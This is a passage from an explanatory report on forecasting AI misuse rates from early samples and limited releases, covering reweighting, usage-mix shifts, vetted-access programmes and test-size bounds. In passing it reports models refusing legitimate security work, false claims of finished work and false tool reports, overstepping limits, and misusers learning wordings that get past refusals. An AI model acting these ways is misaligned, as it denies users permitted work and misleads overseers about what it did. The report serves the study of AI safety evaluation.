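Reweighting works only if every kind of request made later could have appeared in the early sample. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states this formally as the condition that $p_{\text{early}}(x)$ must be above zero wherever $p_{\text{later}}(x)$ is. Suppose the developer adds a voice tool after the test. People now send 50 requests per 100,000 for cloned voices to deceive someone, and the system fulfils 40% of them. This adds 20 misuses per 100,000, bringing the true rate to 90.2. The early sample contains no such requests, so their weight would be 50 divided by zero. The reweighted forecast stays at 70.2 however carefully the evaluator adjusts the other weights.

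For reweighting to work, the system must also respond to each kind of request as it did before. Suppose fraudsters learn which wording works, and compliance with fraud requests rises from 30% to 45%. The true rate is then 100.2, but reweighting still gives 70.2 because it corrects only for the number of fraud attempts.

Some evidence suggests that users become more skilled. In its Economic Index report for March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when comparing users doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country. These were mostly ordinary tasks, and people who got poor results may have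 left before they could count as experienced. But if people with harmful aims also improve with practice, the compliance rate for fraud could rise without any change in the model.

An evaluator could deal with this by treating fraud requests from practised users as a separate category. Narrower categories make it more plausible that the system will respond to requests in each one as it did before. But they also leave fewer early examples in each category, and some may have none, which brings back the first problem.

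### What large weights do to the sample

Even when both conditions hold, reweighting can make a large sample behave like a small one. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose an early sample has 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 are ordinary chat and 100 are agent tasks. Later, each type makes up half of the traffic. Reweighting the sample to match gives each chat request a weight of about 0.5 and each agent task a weight of 50, which reduces the effective sample size to 396. Agent tasks would add 500 per 100,000 to the forecast misuse rate if one of the 100 ended in misuse, and nothing if none did.

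*Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier research reporting that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance, and that large weights make predictions unreliable. The usual mathematical guarantees require a finite average squared weight, but *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction* notes that real data often don't meet this requirement.

As a compromise, Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fraud weight in the three-domain example falls from 2 to about 1.4 and the forecast is 52.6. That forecast is still too low, but it would vary less from sample to sample than the fully corrected one.

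### How quickly people have changed their uses

The best public data on the mix of uses come from the companies that run the chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans. The last column below, calculated from their rounded shares, gives the weight an evaluator would need to adjust a sample from July 2024 to match the mix of uses a year later.

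| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 0.67 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 0.42 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 3.5 |

These weights are modest, so correcting for the change in topics would reduce precision only slightly. But the topics are too broad for forecasting misuse. A request for a fraudulent email would probably count as writing, and an evaluator who gave all writing requests a weight of 0.67 would reduce the 30 fraud successes in the example to 20. If fraud attempts had doubled while other writing declined, the right number would be 60. The usage studies show how much topics and users have changed, but they don't track harmful requests, so they can't supply the weights that a misuse forecast needs.

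The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing what they did, rather than to new users, so the mix of uses would have changed even within a fixed group of users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar change: its participants used ChatGPT for a growing range of topics and more often for sensitive ones such as health and mental health. The range widened markedly after the release of GPT-4o. If the new model caused this, a release can change the requests that a developer is using to forecast its effects.

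Growth also makes a misuse rate harder to interpret. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Work messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, although their number more than tripled. If daily fraud attempts had doubled in that year, their rate per 100,000 messages would have fallen by about two thirds. A developer could then correctly report a falling rate even though more people were being defrauded.

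The mix has kept changing since then. OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) show that the work-related share of use declined steadily through December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the user base was spreading across age groups and deepening in more countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help dominated early non-work use, while practical guidance and information seeking grew later.

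The mix can also change within a few months. On Claude's consumer service, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students being on winter break and partly to an influx of casual users. Forecasters have reason to separate these causes, because the effect of winter break will end when students return, while the influx of casual users may have a lasting effect on the mix.

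The mix of uses can change within days. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A developer who sampled only the week before the deadline would expect far too many tax questions in May and might also overestimate tax fraud.

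Counting conversations instead of requests also changes the weights. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat conversations, tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and image requests averaged 1.08. Counting each conversation once therefore gives tutoring much less weight than counting each request. The misuse rate is measured per request, so its weights should be shares of requests. The study also found that topics in WildChat changed substantially over time.

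### Forecasting with conversations two years old

WildChat makes it possible to test how much an outdated sample worsens a forecast. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those answers with the rates after release.

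Williams and colleagues found a mean multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014). The WildChat forecasts still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

The old conversations were about two years out of date and came from a different group of users, yet using them increased the mean error by only about 40%. That is encouraging for outside researchers who have no access to private conversations. The result is probably less informative about misuse than about the other kinds of misbehaviour that the study tracked. A model can invent a fact in a conversation about almost anything, so the rate at which it does this may stay similar even when the topics change a lot. But a model helps with fraud only when someone asks it to, and such requests may be a tiny and variable share of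 the traffic.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a related analysis on a different set of five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and 19 categories. 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Across all the forecasts, the correlation with real rates was 0.65, which is inflated for the same reason as the 0.91 discussed earlier.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate where use had changed most. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories they considered closest to agent use, such as false reports about tools and false claims of finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That ratio can't describe typical errors. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so the six categories would have to average at least 37, but the same analysis gives a mean error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories.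 The two averages presumably use different methods, and a few very large misses probably produced the figure of 37.

About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An evaluator could give the greetings less weight and the longer conversations more, but the sample still would not represent long tasks that use modern tools, because WildChat contains almost none.

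An outside researcher usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, but the effect of this was fairly small on average. Hiding it from the grader increased the mean error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the study by Williams and colleagues, though the second difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error was roughly three times as large when the grader could not see the reasoning.

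### Separating changed conversations from an unrealistic test

A forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because people's conversations had changed since GPT-5.2, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. In the notation introduced earlier, with the models shortened to their numbers,

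$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}$$

The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the conversations, with the model and simulated environment held fixed. The second measures the effect of changing only the environment, with the conversations kept comparable.

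The first factor produced at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. The largest forecast error overall was about 21-fold, for calculator hacking, so a mismatch in the environment must have multiplied that error by at least 8. Williams and colleagues conclude that the environment caused most of the largest errors, and that engineers may be able to fix many of them.

Changes in conversations can still make forecasts inaccurate. The error of 2.5 is larger than the median forecast error of about 1.5, and it arose in less than four months. The GPT-5.2 sample ran from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 sample from 12 to 26 March. Errors from changed conversations can also cancel out errors from an unrealistic environment. If changed conversations doubled a forecast and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would look perfect, and fixing the environment would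 make it worse.

The first factor reflects changes in the model as well as changes in users, because each replayed conversation includes the earlier answers of the model in use at the time. A conversation with GPT-5.4 may have taken a different course from one with GPT-5.2 even if both users wanted the same thing.

### Changes while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied while a single model was in use with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation was greater within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but for the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, replacing the model made more difference.

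Taken at face value, this means that for a typical category, the choice of sampling weeks can matter as much as the choice of model. Changes in users' requests are one possible cause. Another is that OpenAI updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, while each model was in use, which could change behaviour even if requests stayed the same.

Chance may also explain part of the variation. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from almost 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from the same sample, each week has about 15,000 conversations. Unsafe responses about self-harm, at 5.6 per 100,000, would then appear less than once a week on average, and their weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, for which the researchers had only a short period of data.

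For their forecasts, the researchers sampled from a long period, partly to cover seasonal changes. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have been better. Recent conversations probably resemble next month's use more closely, but Anthropic's tax figures show the risk of relying on a few unusual days. Forecasters could sample mainly from recent weeks and add conversations from the same season a year earlier, provided the product has not changed much since.

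### New tools and new kinds of user

The small forecast errors in OpenAI's study show that the method copes with gradual change, but the study did not test it on a sudden change in what a model can do. Williams and colleagues explicitly warn against reading the results as evidence that forecasts would hold up after one. All four models served ordinary ChatGPT users within a period of about eight months, and the sample left out the API, Codex and business accounts.

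ChatGPT's mix of uses changed more suddenly after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Chatterji and colleagues found a large spike in multimedia requests in April 2025, and the share of such requests stayed above its earlier level after the spike faded. An evaluator with a sample from March could have given more weight to the image requests in it. But people may not yet have been asking for images that only the new tool could make, such as a convincing fake receipt, and reweighting the old requests would not have shown how often the new tool would produce them when asked.

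People can also move to a different product. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of its API were automated, meaning that the user delegated a task and had little further involvement, compared with about 50% on Claude's consumer service. By February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% on the API since August and fallen by 18% on the consumer service. Much of the coding had moved off the consumer service, so its conversations alone might have given the false impression that people were losing interest in coding. If fraudsters began to automate their work in the same way, the misuse rate in a chat sample could fall while fraud increased on the API.

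The same task can take far fewer prompts when it moves to another product. In Anthropic's June figures, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median was a single human prompt. A chatbot used to write a scam may therefore have 13 chances to detect the purpose and refuse, whereas an agent may get only one request and then do the rest itself. A compliance rate measured in chat might not apply to the agent, even if the number of fraud attempts were known exactly.

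## Early and limited releases as a test of wide release

A developer can also learn about misuse by giving a system to a small group of real users before everyone else. These users may be private beta testers or vetted partners. In a staged release, they are the users of a weaker version released before the stronger ones. A limited release has a large advantage over a prompt set because it can show how often people ask for harmful help as well as how often they get it. But the first users are almost never a random sample of the later ones, and they may use a different system.

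### How the first users come to differ

Developers choose who gets early access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations among the checks for Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. These checks are meant to keep misusers out, so a low misuse rate among the people admitted may only show that the checks work. Companies that want to build products with Daybreak apply, and OpenAI contacts those whose workflows suit the programme. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, so commercial reasons may also affect who gets in early.

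People also have to volunteer for a beta, and someone planning a fraud has little reason to prove their identity to join one when they could wait for the public version. But some volunteers are security researchers, who ask for working attacks on software far more often than ordinary users do. A classifier without information about their authorisation could count many of these requests as attempted misuse.

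Misusers need time to learn what a new system will do and which wordings get past its refusals, so a two-week beta may end before they have found out. Sometimes they learn quickly, especially when many work together. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter. Internet trolls sent it offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it.

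If misuse is rare, the system stays the same and everyone sends about the same number of requests, the three effects multiply:

$$R_{\text{early}} \approx R_{\text{wide}} \times v \times h \times k$$

Here $v$ is how likely a misuser is to apply compared with other people, $h$ is how likely the developer is to admit a misuser who applies compared with other applicants, and $k$ is how many successes an early misuser has compared with a misuser after wide release. In the invented example from the start, the misuse rate was 40.2 per 100,000 requests. If $v$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 0.5, the early rate will be about 1 per 100,000, too low by a factor of 40.

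A developer who knew all three numbers could correct the forecast. But $v$ depends on people who never applied, and $h$ depends on the intentions of people the developer turned away. If $h$ were really 0.05, an early rate of 1 would imply a later rate of 80.

### The first ten sites of an energy programme

Economists call this problem site selection bias when it affects places rather than individuals. It is hard to measure because doing so requires sound evaluations of the same programme at many sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines a programme that had been evaluated this way. The company Opower mails households a letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and gives tips on saving energy. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households,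 or about one in twelve in the United States.

Allcott used detailed data on 508,295 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, then compared the predictions with the results of the later trials.

| Sites | Average saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101, predicted by a linear formula | 1.92% |
| Later 101, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
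| Later 101, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by factors of about 1.5 and 1.3. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Conditions for forecasting were good, with ten separate trials around the country, a large sample and nearly the same letter everywhere.

Reweighting the early figure using household data hardly changed it, and the linear formula made it less accurate. At the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others. The later sites had more of these homes, so the formula predicted larger savings there, but the actual savings were smaller. Across the 101 later sites, predicted savings were not positively correlated with actual savings.

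Both methods rely on the same assumption. If $\tau_s(x)$ is the average saving at site $s$ among households with measured traits $x$, then the early and later sites must agree on average once the traits are the same:

$$E[\tau_s(x) \mid \text{early}] = E[\tau_s(x) \mid \text{later}]$$

Adjusting for household characteristics fails when the sites differ in something the household data leave out. Investor-owned utilities mostly joined later, after the first trials had gone well, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to letters from the utility. Nobody could infer this from a household's floor area and heating. Areas with richer and more environmentalist residents tended to join early and to save more. Yet within the first ten sites, households in richer neighbourhoods did not save detectably more than others, so Allcott had no reason, based on the household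 data, to adjust for income.

Utilities also tended to start with customers who used a lot of electricity, and then to expand. On average, each new site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. When Allcott used data on all 111 sites to adjust for differences between utilities, he could explain just under a third of the remaining decline over time. Measuring every relevant characteristic is "notoriously difficult", according to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study.

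Early sites can be unrepresentative without anyone acting in bad faith. The founders of Opower approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten partners, and starting with the most responsive customers is a sensible use of money. Allcott objects to treating the results as if the sites had been chosen at random. Savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten random sites would typically be wrong by about 0.14 points. The figure for the first ten was 0.36 points above the average for all 111. Statistical correction using data on the utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and with more it still did worse than random selection.

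A medical example in the same paper is closer to vetted access. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later showed that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

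The selection error for AI misuse could be much larger than Opower's. A developer who vets its first users is trying to exclude the people who will determine the later misuse rate. Opower did not screen out households that would respond badly to its energy letters, and nobody receiving the letters was trying to defeat the programme.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes. It worried that people might use the largest version to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest version first, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November. OpenAI went ahead partly because it had found "minimal evidence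 of misuse so far".

This evidence mostly covered what people said in public. Anyone could download the released versions and run them privately, so OpenAI could not count requests. Its researchers instead watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear instances of people sharing malicious code. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning.

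Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this method. They thought state-sponsored groups and similar organisations were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but these were also the hardest to observe. OpenAI would therefore have seen quiet forums whether misuse was rare or was skilled and private.

OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to the larger versions, under an agreement that allowed only non-commercial use. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might exploit the model. This work was useful for understanding how people could misuse GPT-2, but it could not show how often they would, because researchers generate only as much propaganda as an experiment needs.

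Each stage also tested a different model. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so a fraudster who found the 124-million version useless might have found the full version worth using. Solaiman and colleagues expected another abrupt change if someone built a simple public interface for producing text at scale, because unskilled people could then misuse the model. They called this "a substantial threat" but said its timing was hard to predict.

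### The misuse that OpenAI expected and the misuse it met

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through an API, starting with a private beta. This time the requests went through OpenAI's own service, so its staff could see much more of how people used the model.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares this experience with what the company had prepared for. OpenAI had expected influence operations above all, in which people would use GPT-3 to write misleading political content. It had also expected people to use its coding model, Codex, to write malware. In practice it stopped "hundreds of actors" with a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others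 would be.

OpenAI had guessed poorly at the attempt rates $a_d$ in the misuse rate formula, although it had studied misuse since 2018 and consulted outside experts. Tests with prompts would not have corrected these guesses. OpenAI found that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice, partly because the benchmarks' prompts differed in style from real requests.

OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected misuse to resemble past influence operations, in which people wrote long misleading articles by hand. After a pilot study of longer answers, it concluded that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw attention to it, might be the greater risk.

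The 2022 account is good evidence that real use can correct a developer's expectations, but it doesn't show that the private beta predicted later misuse, because it treats nearly two years as one period and doesn't compare the beta with what followed. OpenAI ended the API waiting list once it had more confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. That is a reasonable condition for widening access, but it isn't a prediction of how much misuse there would be. OpenAI also mentions that some kinds of output, such as erotic content, were correlated with misuse. Erotic content could therefore be a candidate for a stand-in domain, but OpenAI gives no figure for the correlation.

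### Vetted access in 2026

Some early users in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, use a system that behaves very differently from the public one. The programme has two tiers. Users in the Blue tier get OpenAI's general models without some of the usual filters, and users in the more restricted Red tier also get models trained for security work. In August 2026 OpenAI reported how often each system completed a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red tier's model, 95.0%.

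Vetting therefore moves the two parts of the misuse rate, the attempt rate and the compliance rate, in opposite directions. The next table uses OpenAI's completion rates to stand in for compliance rates on malicious requests, and its attempt rates are invented.

| Group | Malicious attempts per 100,000 requests | Compliance rate | Successful misuses per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tier | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
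| Public | 100 | 1.5% | 1.5 |

The Red tier's rate would be a fairly good forecast here, wrong by a factor of 1.6, but only because two very large differences nearly cancel. With 1,000 attempts per 100,000 public requests, it would be wrong by a factor of 16. The Red tier's record would also not predict what would happen if OpenAI gave its model to the public. With 100 attempts per 100,000 requests and 95% compliance, the misuse rate would be 95 per 100,000.

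OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced security functions to a small group of alpha testers, and later to the Blue tier. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. A few days would give misusers little time to learn how to misuse the model. The public version also won't build a proof-of-concept exploit, so the alpha testers' experience with the advanced functions is weak evidence about the public version.

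OpenAI published other evidence about Astra's safety before and at its launch. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can also refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a forecast would need a separate compliance rate for them. Neither document gives a misuse rate for the first organisations or for later users. Both came out too early to compare these rates, but OpenAI could still publish the comparison.

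A more useful test may come from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it went first to selected Red tier customers, and that OpenAI would extend it to all approved ones over the following weeks. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco already use it. The early and later customers would have the same model and would have passed the same kind of vetting, so comparing their misuse rates would show how well misuse at a few large companies predicts misuse among a broader group of professionals. It wouldn't show how well misuse among professionals predicts misuse by the public. The article gives rates only for misbehaviour by the model, not for misuse by customers. In graded tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits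 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

Developers also change their systems between releases. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests because their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. A compliance rate measured with early users of GPT-6 Astra therefore might not hold for its successor. If misuse then stayed low, that alone would not show whether the early rate had been a good predictor or the adjustment had worked.

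### Why case counts are not misuse rates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, which describe cases of misuse their investigators have found. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* mentions OpenAI's reports of criminals who tried to automate malware campaigns, and says the company banned accounts with suspicious activity. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI said it was "seeing more attempts" to use its models to cause harm. Such statements show which kinds of misuse exist, but calculating a misuse rate also requires the total number of requests, which was not reported with either the "hundreds of actors" in 2022 or the "more attempts" in 2026.

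Even with a denominator, the number of cases depends on how hard the developer looked. If people send $N$ requests, a share $r$ of them end in misuse, and investigators find a share $s$ of those, then

$$\text{cases found} = N \times r \times s$$

In another invented example, use of a system doubles from one quarter to the next and its misuse rate halves.

| Quarter | Requests | Misuses per 100,000 requests | Total misuses | Share found | Cases found |
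|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 million | 40 | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |
| Second | 200 million | 20 | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |

The number of cases triples between the two quarterly reports because the investigators have improved. The rate of misuse has fallen by half and the total has not changed, but a reader of the reports might think misuse was growing out of control. A developer that cut its investigations team would report fewer cases, and a reader could just as easily conclude that misuse had fallen when it had not.

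Detection effort also varies between domains. OpenAI says its misuse detection systems at first focused on the risks it had anticipated, such as misleading political content. An early tally of cases would therefore have overstated the share of political misuse and missed much of the medical spam. A developer that used this tally to decide where to look next could have kept confirming its expectations for some time.

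Account bans have further problems as a measure of misuse. One person may open a new account after each ban, and a banned account may have sent one harmful request or thousands. A developer may also ban people for attempts that the model refused, which would not count toward the misuse rate.

Developers can estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. If one finds 100 cases, the other finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists, the first method caught a quarter of the second's cases. If it also caught about a quarter of all misuse, the total would be about 400. Clumsy misuse is easier for both methods to catch, so the true total is probably higher. Grading a random sample of all requests, as OpenAI did to check its deployment simulations, is simpler, and the result doesn't depend on where investigators chose to look.

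### Misusers choose where to try

The formula for the misuse rate has separate numbers for attempts and compliance, but the two can be linked, because misusers notice what works and do more of it. In the invented example, fraud has 100 attempts per 100,000 requests and a compliance rate of 30%. Suppose this 30% is the average of two kinds of fraud with 50 attempts each, and the system complies with 10% of one and 50% of the other, for 5 + 25 = 30 successes. If fraudsters learn the difference and make 90 of their 100 attempts with the second kind, successes rise to 1 + 45 = 46, even though the system and the total number of attempts are the same.

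More generally, if there are $A$ attempts and a share $p_d$ of them goes to domain $d$, then

$$R = A\sum_d p_d\,c_d \le A \max_d c_d$$

As misusers learn what works, the misuse rate moves from the average compliance rate towards the highest. A limited release with few misusers will show little of this movement, so a forecast that multiplies early attempts by compliance rates will be too low even if those rates were measured accurately.

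Misusers can also undo part of a fix by switching to another kind of fraud. If the developer cuts compliance with the second kind to 10%, it may expect only 10 of 100 attempts to succeed. But if 90 of those attempts move to a third kind with a compliance rate of 40%, 37 will succeed. The developer's test of the second kind would show a large, real improvement, even though total fraud would fall by only a fifth.

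How far misusers move between domains depends on what they want. Someone who wants money may try any profitable scheme, but someone who wants to harass a particular person is unlikely to switch to medical spam. Some will go to another company's system, which lowers the attempt rate on this one without reducing overall harm. Misusers have the most reason to leave the domains that a developer tests most and defends best. Both attempts and compliance could therefore be low in a well-tested domain while misuse rose elsewhere.

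### What a limited release does well

A limited release can help forecast the misuse rate, but the stronger reason for one is usually to find and fix problems before wide release. In OpenAI's 2022 account, real users revealed kinds of misuse that its experts had not thought important, and OpenAI could change its rules and classifiers before it ended the waiting list. Limited access can also show that a model is too cautious. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work, and its successor completed 95.0% of the test requests, up from 57.3%.

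A limited release is also more informative when misuse appears than when it doesn't. If vetted users misuse a system, unvetted users will probably misuse it more often, so the early rate is a rough minimum for wide release. Finding no misuse is much weaker evidence because the early users are vetted and few.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing systems step by step, which the company calls iterative deployment. The argument is that if AI improves continuously, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as the approach for a discontinuous world, where each system calls for "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. For predicting misuse, the argument depends on whether the next system will resemble the current one in the ways that matter. How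 fraudsters use one chatbot may be a fair guide to how they would use a slightly better one, but it could be a poor guide to how they would use an agent that can run the whole fraud.

Who chooses the first users affects which uses an early release reveals, as well as how well it forecasts misuse after wide release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This could bring in people the developer would not have thought of and protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

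### What a developer would have to record

To use a limited release as a forecast, a developer would need records that case reports don't contain:

- the number of requests at each stage, by product and type of user, so that every count of misuse has a denominator
- attempts and successes in each domain, from a random sample of requests that the same judge grades at every stage
- how many people applied, how many the developer admitted, and why it rejected the others
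- how long each user has had access, so that the developer can follow the same accounts and see whether misuse rises with practice
- the exact model, filters and refusal settings that each group used, with the date of every change
- a forecast of the rate after wider release, in writing, before access widens.

After access widens, the developer can divide the new misuse rate by the early one. If the ratios for three models are 8, 12 and 20, an early rate of 1 per 100,000 for a fourth model would suggest a later rate between 8 and 20 per 100,000. This range is wide, and it assumes that the developer has not changed its vetting or the kind of product it is releasing. The estimate would still be far better than assuming that the early rate will continue. The developer should also check whether it is better than the previous-rate baseline, which needs no limited release.

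If a product is safe enough for the public, its developer could avoid most of the selection by giving the new model to a random 1% of existing accounts. Without applications or vetting, $v$ and $h$ would both be close to 1, unless misusers opened extra accounts to improve their chances. Misusers would still need time to learn, so the developer could run the trial longer. Random admission would be reckless for a model that can break into well-protected systems. The developer has to vet that model's first users, and should expect their misuse rate to be a poor forecast of the public's.

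## Rare misuse and the size of the test

A test can miss misuse because it is too small, even if its requests come from exactly the right mix of users and uses. In the invented example with three domains, the misuse rate was 40.2 per 100,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain no misuse about two times in three, but at the same rate, 100 million requests would contain 40,200 misuses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events too unlikely to show up in testing will occur with some regularity once the public uses a model.

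### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a system fails on each request with probability $p$, and an evaluator tests $n$ independent requests. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

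By the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. A system that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in 100 million requests. The true number could also be zero, since the rule gives an upper limit and not an estimate.

The bound applies to whatever population the evaluator sampled. If the 1,000 requests came from all traffic, the misuse rate could be as high as 300 per 100,000 requests. If they were all harmful requests, the model could comply with up to 0.3% of such requests. In the invented example, 310 of every 100,000 requests were attempts at misuse, so the misuse rate would be at most 0.93 per 100,000, or 930 misuses in 100 million requests. Testing only harmful requests gives a much tighter bound on the misuse rate, but the evaluator has to know the attempt rate, and the harmful requests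 in the test have to resemble real ones.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients. In AI evaluation, 1,000 harmful prompts spread evenly over ten domains give only 100 trials per domain, so a domain with no failures still has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate.

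*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. If a judge catches only half of harmful responses, the bound from 1,000 clean trials doubles to 0.6%. The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 20 versions of each of 50 questions and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the test has only 50 independent trials and a bound of about 6%.

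### How rare a behaviour an audit can find

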